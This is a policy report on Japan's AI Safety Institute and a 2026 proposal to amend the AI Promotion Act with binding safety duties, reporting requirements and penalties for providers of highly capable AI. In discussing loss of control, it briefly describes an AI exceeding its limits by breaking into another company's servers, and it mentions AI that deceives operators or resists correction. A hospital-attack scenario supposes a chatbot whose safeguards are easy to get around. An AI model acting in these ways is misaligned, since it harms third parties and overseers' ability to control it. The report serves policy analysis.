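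Members of the working group had already doubted whether AISI could do everything people wanted from it. Some asked for clear priorities and a timeline, and one questioned whether it should handle national security or only give technical support. In response, the Cabinet Office proposed combining three foreign approaches: government testing as in Britain and the United States, legal rules as in the EU, and the shared research and open-source tools that Singapore, Canada and South Korea favour. In Japan's version, companies and public bodies would write benchmarks together, and the government would be able to run them. This suits a small institute better than copying the British model would. But industry benchmarks mostly test whether a product works properly, and they may reveal little about what an attacker could do with a new frontier model.

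### Work with other institutes

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network began in November 2024 as a group of "AI safety institutes" and took its present name a year later. Britain coordinates it, and AISI leads its work on joint testing.

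In these exercises, several institutes run tests together and compare methods. The second exercise examined how to evaluate models in different languages, which matters to Japan because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

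Cooperation with individual countries is more limited. The second plan provides for exchanges of views with CAISI and the UK institute on evaluation and standards. AISI has compared Japanese and American guidelines to show where they match, and in January 2026 it took Japanese security companies to a red-teaming contest in Singapore. It held its first joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute on 8 and 9 October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people took part and that the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and red-teaming multimodal systems.

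All this gives AISI better methods, but it still needs models to use them on.

### What would AISI need to test frontier models?

Testing a model is most useful before its release, when the developer can still fix it or hold it back. AISI needs the developer's cooperation to do this, and so far it has two memorandums of cooperation. The first, with Anthropic, dates from 29 October 2025 and covers the exchange of information and best practice on evaluation, according to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The second, with OpenAI, dates from 29 May 2026. J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes it as an agreement to explore cooperation on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity.

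Neither summary mentions access to unreleased models, but the Cabinet Office plans for AISI to evaluate new products from companies that have signed memorandums. The party subcommittee wants developers around the world to commission AISI to test their models before release. Developers have little reason to agree until AISI can offer expertise they can't get from the British or American institutes. That expertise would most plausibly be in Japanese language and culture.

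Japan has obtained early access by another route. In May 2026, The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Japanese government and companies would get the model within two weeks, under American plans. The access was meant to help them strengthen their defences, not to let AISI judge whether the model was safe to release. Even Britain's early access is not entirely secure. In October, its AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep early access for safety testing after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

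AISI also needs computing power and a secure place to work. The UK institute has priority access to computing, whereas part of Japan's ¥8.8 billion is for developing a dedicated test facility. Information security may be harder to fix, because AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and its member bodies follow different rules for handling information. A developer may therefore hesitate to hand over an unreleased model. The Cabinet Office wants to use Japan's security-clearance system to address this.

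AISI still lacks the legal authority to compel a developer to provide a model. Even the party subcommittee's proposal to have the Cabinet Office share formal responsibility for AISI would require a change in the law. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi said in July 2026 that the promised review of the AI Promotion Act and a stronger AISI should enable the government to evaluate high-performance AI. The amendments outlined in November would widen the institute's role by law.

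## How was the plan received, and why is Japan now proposing binding duties?

One business federation responded to the second plan by asking the government to keep relying on voluntary guidelines. Five months later, a government working group proposed binding duties for providers of the most capable AI. Its main reasons were that new models had raised the risk of serious harm and that some companies had not cooperated with state inquiries under Article 16. The Act's voluntary approach would still apply to everyone else.

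### Reactions to the plans

The government published a draft of the second plan in June 2026 and invited comments before taking it to the Cabinet, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a federation whose members include many internet companies, sent 25 comments on 23 June in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026).

JANE's first complaint was that the government had allowed less than a week for comments, too little time to find out what industry thought. JANE asked for about a month. It had already made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines.

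The government had allowed more time for comments before the Act passed. It took comments on the February 2025 report behind the Act for about four weeks and received 4,557, according to the Cabinet Office. Individuals sent 4,217, and the other 340 came from 38 organisations, including newspaper publishers, record companies, an anime and film association and consumer advisers. The comments addressed the case for a law, since neither plan existed yet. A deadline of less than a week favours organisations with full-time policy staff, which many creators' and consumer groups don't have.

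In several comments, JANE asked for clearer rules. It wanted the government to define how much human involvement phrases such as "human in the loop" require, and to explain how this involvement fits with agents that act on their own. It also wanted to know who is liable when an agent causes damage. The government had published a guide to civil liability in April 2026, but JANE said it had too few examples to help companies design a service.

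The industry group JANE agreed that government should adopt AI first, but warned that public procurement still shuts out start-ups through excessive specifications, demands for a track record and single-year budgets. It also said the main obstacle to AX was a shortage of people who understand both AI and the workplace.

On regulation, JANE accepted that the government should keep reviewing the law, but wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the basis. It opposed any duty to disclose trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. It also proposed that companies that follow the guidelines should face reduced or no liability if their AI causes harm.

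The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had set out its own position a month earlier, on 19 May 2026, in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). The white paper describes three "paradigm shifts": from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", from what AI can be used for to what only humans can do, and from the strength of regulation to the "design of trust". The first two also appear in the draft of the second plan, but the party and the government were working on AI policy at the same time, so the overlap doesn't show which influenced the other. The third shift suggests that the party saw little use in debating how much to regulate.

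### The argument over a light approach

The case for a light approach predates both plans. In February 2025, the government's study group on AI law, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, recommended combining existing laws with guidelines and continuing to study whether more was needed. In November 2025, after the Act passed, the Cabinet Office presented it in slides as a legal model for the world.

Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, had argued in *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (2024) that a general AI law would almost inevitably regulate too much or too little. People in Japan were not yet using AI much, he wrote, so lawmakers had little experience of what goes wrong. He preferred to start from specific situations and divide duties among developers, providers and users.

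That argument is weaker now for some risks. By 2026, models could find and exploit software flaws, which is a specific danger, and the providers of those models can be identified. Shishido had also called for a suitable mix of binding and non-binding rules, which is consistent with the narrow law that the working group he now chairs is proposing.

JANE argues that the cost of continually adjusting to new rules, from planning a product to selling it, may lead companies not to build it. But JANE also wrote that without relief from liability, companies have no incentive to follow soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines. If that is right, guidelines alone will not do much to restrain a company that sees no advantage in following them. Reduced liability would supply an incentive, but people harmed by a company that had followed the guidelines could then recover less compensation from it. Because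 the guidelines are loosely worded, many companies could claim to have followed them.

Others wanted firmer rules. On 29 June 2026, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council published an opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026). They wrote that reform should create or strengthen rules where the risk requires it, as well as loosen them, and that the state should improve enforcement so that companies compete on equal terms. But they wanted rules to specify results instead of detailed methods, so that companies could choose how to comply.

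The main objection to stronger rules is that Japan may not be able to enforce its law abroad. The burden would then fall mostly on Japanese companies, while the most capable models come from the United States. Companies that can't tell whether a law applies to them may also hold back on AI. Both are good reasons to avoid a broad or vague law. A narrow law that also covers foreign services would address much of the objection, although it would still be hard to enforce.

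### The working group reviews the Act

The review began in autumn 2026. On 22 October, a new government council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, listed the AI Promotion Act among five issues for discussion. At that point the government expected to work out how to strengthen AI governance after the New Year, according to 日本時事新聞.

The detailed work went to the Expert Panel's working group on the legal system. Its seven members are Shishido, two other professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

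At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The minutes omit the names of the members who spoke, but their views appear in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

One view was that Article 16 works in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another was that the article's provision on harm applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, so it is unclear whether the state can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Members also saw a gap in industry-specific laws, which cover how people use AI but not how models are developed and tested.

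Some members urged caution because they did not want an AI law to take over problems that privacy or industry laws already handle. Others raised stronger measures, including emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety is at stake. They also asked what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when nobody knows who developed them.

On 11 November, officials presented a first draft. It divided AI into systems above and below a certain capability level, and risks into specified risks and all others. Of the four resulting combinations, only highly capable AI posing a specified risk had a strong case for binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would handle the other three. The officials also gave priority to regulating providers, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

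On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related systems. According to ifeng's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), Kyodo News reported two days later that the government planned to publish its overall reform proposal by the end of the year. The October timetable had suggested a later date.

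On 18 November, the group considered a fuller outline by circulating papers instead of meeting. The outline included the finding on Article 16 that some companies had not cooperated with the state's inquiries. 日本時事新聞 reports that the drafters did not name the companies or the inquiries. They may have had in mind problems like X Corp's failure to answer the government's request over Grok by mid-January, but nothing in the outline connects the finding to that case.

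The finding supports a power to demand information, because an inquiry is of little use if the company with the evidence can ignore it. It supports the rest of the proposal less strongly, because it doesn't show how often companies refused, or whether those that cooperated then ignored the government's advice. The drafters justified the safety duties by citing growing concern in 2026 about cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour, and by noting that the EU and California already impose duties on developers.

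On 27 November, the government presented the outline of a draft bill at a working group meeting. It aims to complete the bill "early" and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

### What the proposal would require

The outline of 18 November lists five matters for the law to cover:

1. Providers of highly capable AI services must take measures to keep them safe.
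2. Providers must report serious harm, and the state can require them to submit reports.
3. The state can recommend safety measures and then order them.
4. Companies that breach a reporting duty or an order face penalties.
5. AISI gets a wider role.

The safety duty concerns cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and similar serious disruption, whether caused by misuse or by AI behaving unexpectedly. In Kyodo's account of the later outline, providers would, for example, have to make their AI refuse questions about attack methods or building biological weapons, according to Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). They would also have to prevent it from exceeding its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to.

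That last example is a fairly mild case of loss of control, a risk that neither plan names. The bill would be the first measure in Japan's AI strategy to require companies to guard against loss of control, although the examples don't include AI that deceives its operators or resists correction.

The drafters call the penalties "indirect". Japan would punish a company for defying government orders, not for developing or using AI, or immediately for poor safety measures. Kyodo describes a sequence in which the government first recommends improvements, then orders them if the company ignores the recommendation, and penalizes the company if it still refuses.

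The November papers are less clear on two points. One passage in the 18 November outline would allow a penalty for ignoring a recommendation, but its list of legal provisions mentions only reporting duties and orders. It is also unclear whether a company that fails to report an accident on its own initiative would face a penalty immediately or only after ignoring a request. Waiting until a request is ignored would be more lenient toward honest mistakes, but a company could keep quiet and hope the government never asked.

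Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. A company that builds another company's AI into its own product would probably not face the full duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The drafters are also considering an exemption for specialised AI that poses little risk by design. People who use AI would not face these penalties.

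### What the companies told the group

On 11 November the group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions (SoftBank's AI developer) from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office kept the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI confidential. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions took different positions on who should have duties and when.

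Anthropic supported binding rules. Its Japanese company told the group that voluntary efforts by developers are "insufficient" and backed clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested compulsory reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. To limit the paperwork, it wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries. It also wanted its reports to the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any duty in Japan.

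Google was more cautious, advising against a rigid approach and asking the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to cover only cases such as actual serious harm in Japan, and to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether its models are open-weight.

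SB Intuitions was mainly concerned with fairness between domestic and foreign companies. It argued that if the law did not reach services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would carry more of the burden. It asked for rules that work the same way wherever the provider or its servers are. Like JANE, it wanted the government to ask only for the information it needs in reports and to protect trade secrets.

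The clearest disagreement is over timing. Anthropic's proposal would give the government regular information about risks before any harm occurred, while Google would mostly have the government wait until after. Waiting keeps reports few and relevant, but it also means the government learns least about the rare disasters the law is supposed to prevent.

Anthropic and Google also disagree about which developers to regulate. Anthropic wants rules only for the most advanced developers, while Google wants common standards for everyone. Both positions have commercial consequences. Anthropic's approach would spare smaller companies but put most of the cost on Anthropic and its closest rivals, while Google's would also bind the smaller and open-weight developers that compete with Google.

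The outline of 18 November reflects some of what each company wanted. Its capability threshold is closer to Anthropic's position, and its duty to report harm that has already occurred is closer to Google's. Its coverage of foreign services meets SB Intuitions' main demand. But the drafters also want the government to obtain information quickly before serious harm occurs, if it is likely, which goes further than Google proposed. The five provisions do not include regular risk reports.

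### If a foreign model enabled serious cyberattacks

Suppose criminals use a popular foreign chatbot to break into Japanese hospitals. Investigators find that the model identifies flaws in hospital software and writes working attacks, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The chatbot's developer has many users in Japan and declines to discuss the matter.

| Stage | Current Act | November outline |
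|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | Guidelines recommend testing and safeguards | Company must take safety measures |
| Finding out what happened | Government asks for information | Company must report serious harm and answer the government's requests |
| Getting the model fixed | Government gives guidance and advice | Government recommends changes, then orders them |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | Penalty for defying a reporting duty or an order |

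Under the current Act, the government could analyse the attacks, because they have already harmed people, and warn hospitals. Police could pursue the criminals under existing law. But nobody could use the Act to force the company to hand over its records or fix the model.

Under the outline, the company should have made the model refuse such requests. After the attacks, it would have to report them and answer the government's questions. AISI could presumably help judge whether a proposed fix works, if the law gives it that role and it has the staff by then. If the company did nothing, the government would move from a recommendation to an order and then to a penalty.

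This would be a real increase in power, but it might work slowly because the recommendation and the order each give the company time to respond. Criminals would keep using the model in the meantime. The five provisions mention neither emergency orders, which a member had raised in October, nor a power to suspend the service. Unless the bill adds one of these, hospitals would still depend on their own defences during the first days of an attack.

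The government's leverage would also depend on the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries and customers in Japan, so they would have a reason to comply. A company with no office or assets there could ignore both the order and the fine. If the model were open-weight, even a cooperative developer could not fix or recall copies that criminals had already downloaded.

### What was still undecided

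At the end of November the government had not set the capability threshold. The working group had papers comparing two foreign thresholds, both based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations or more poses systemic risk, while California and some other American states set the threshold at 10^26. A member of the group pointed out that the computation needed for a given capability will fall, so a dangerous model could eventually be below a fixed threshold. Measuring what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it requires good tests and someone able to run them. The government had also not decided how many Japanese users would bring a foreign service under the law.

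The size of the penalties was not settled either. The 18 November outline gave no amounts. Two days after the 27 November meeting, Faisal (2026) reported in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that companies could face on-site inspections and fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and that individuals could face up to a year in prison. The Jiji and Kyodo accounts do not include these figures, so they are best treated as provisional. The maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million and far below the EU's ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For the largest AI companies, inspections and possible prison terms would probably matter more than the fine.

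Nor has the government given a date for submitting the bill to the Diet.
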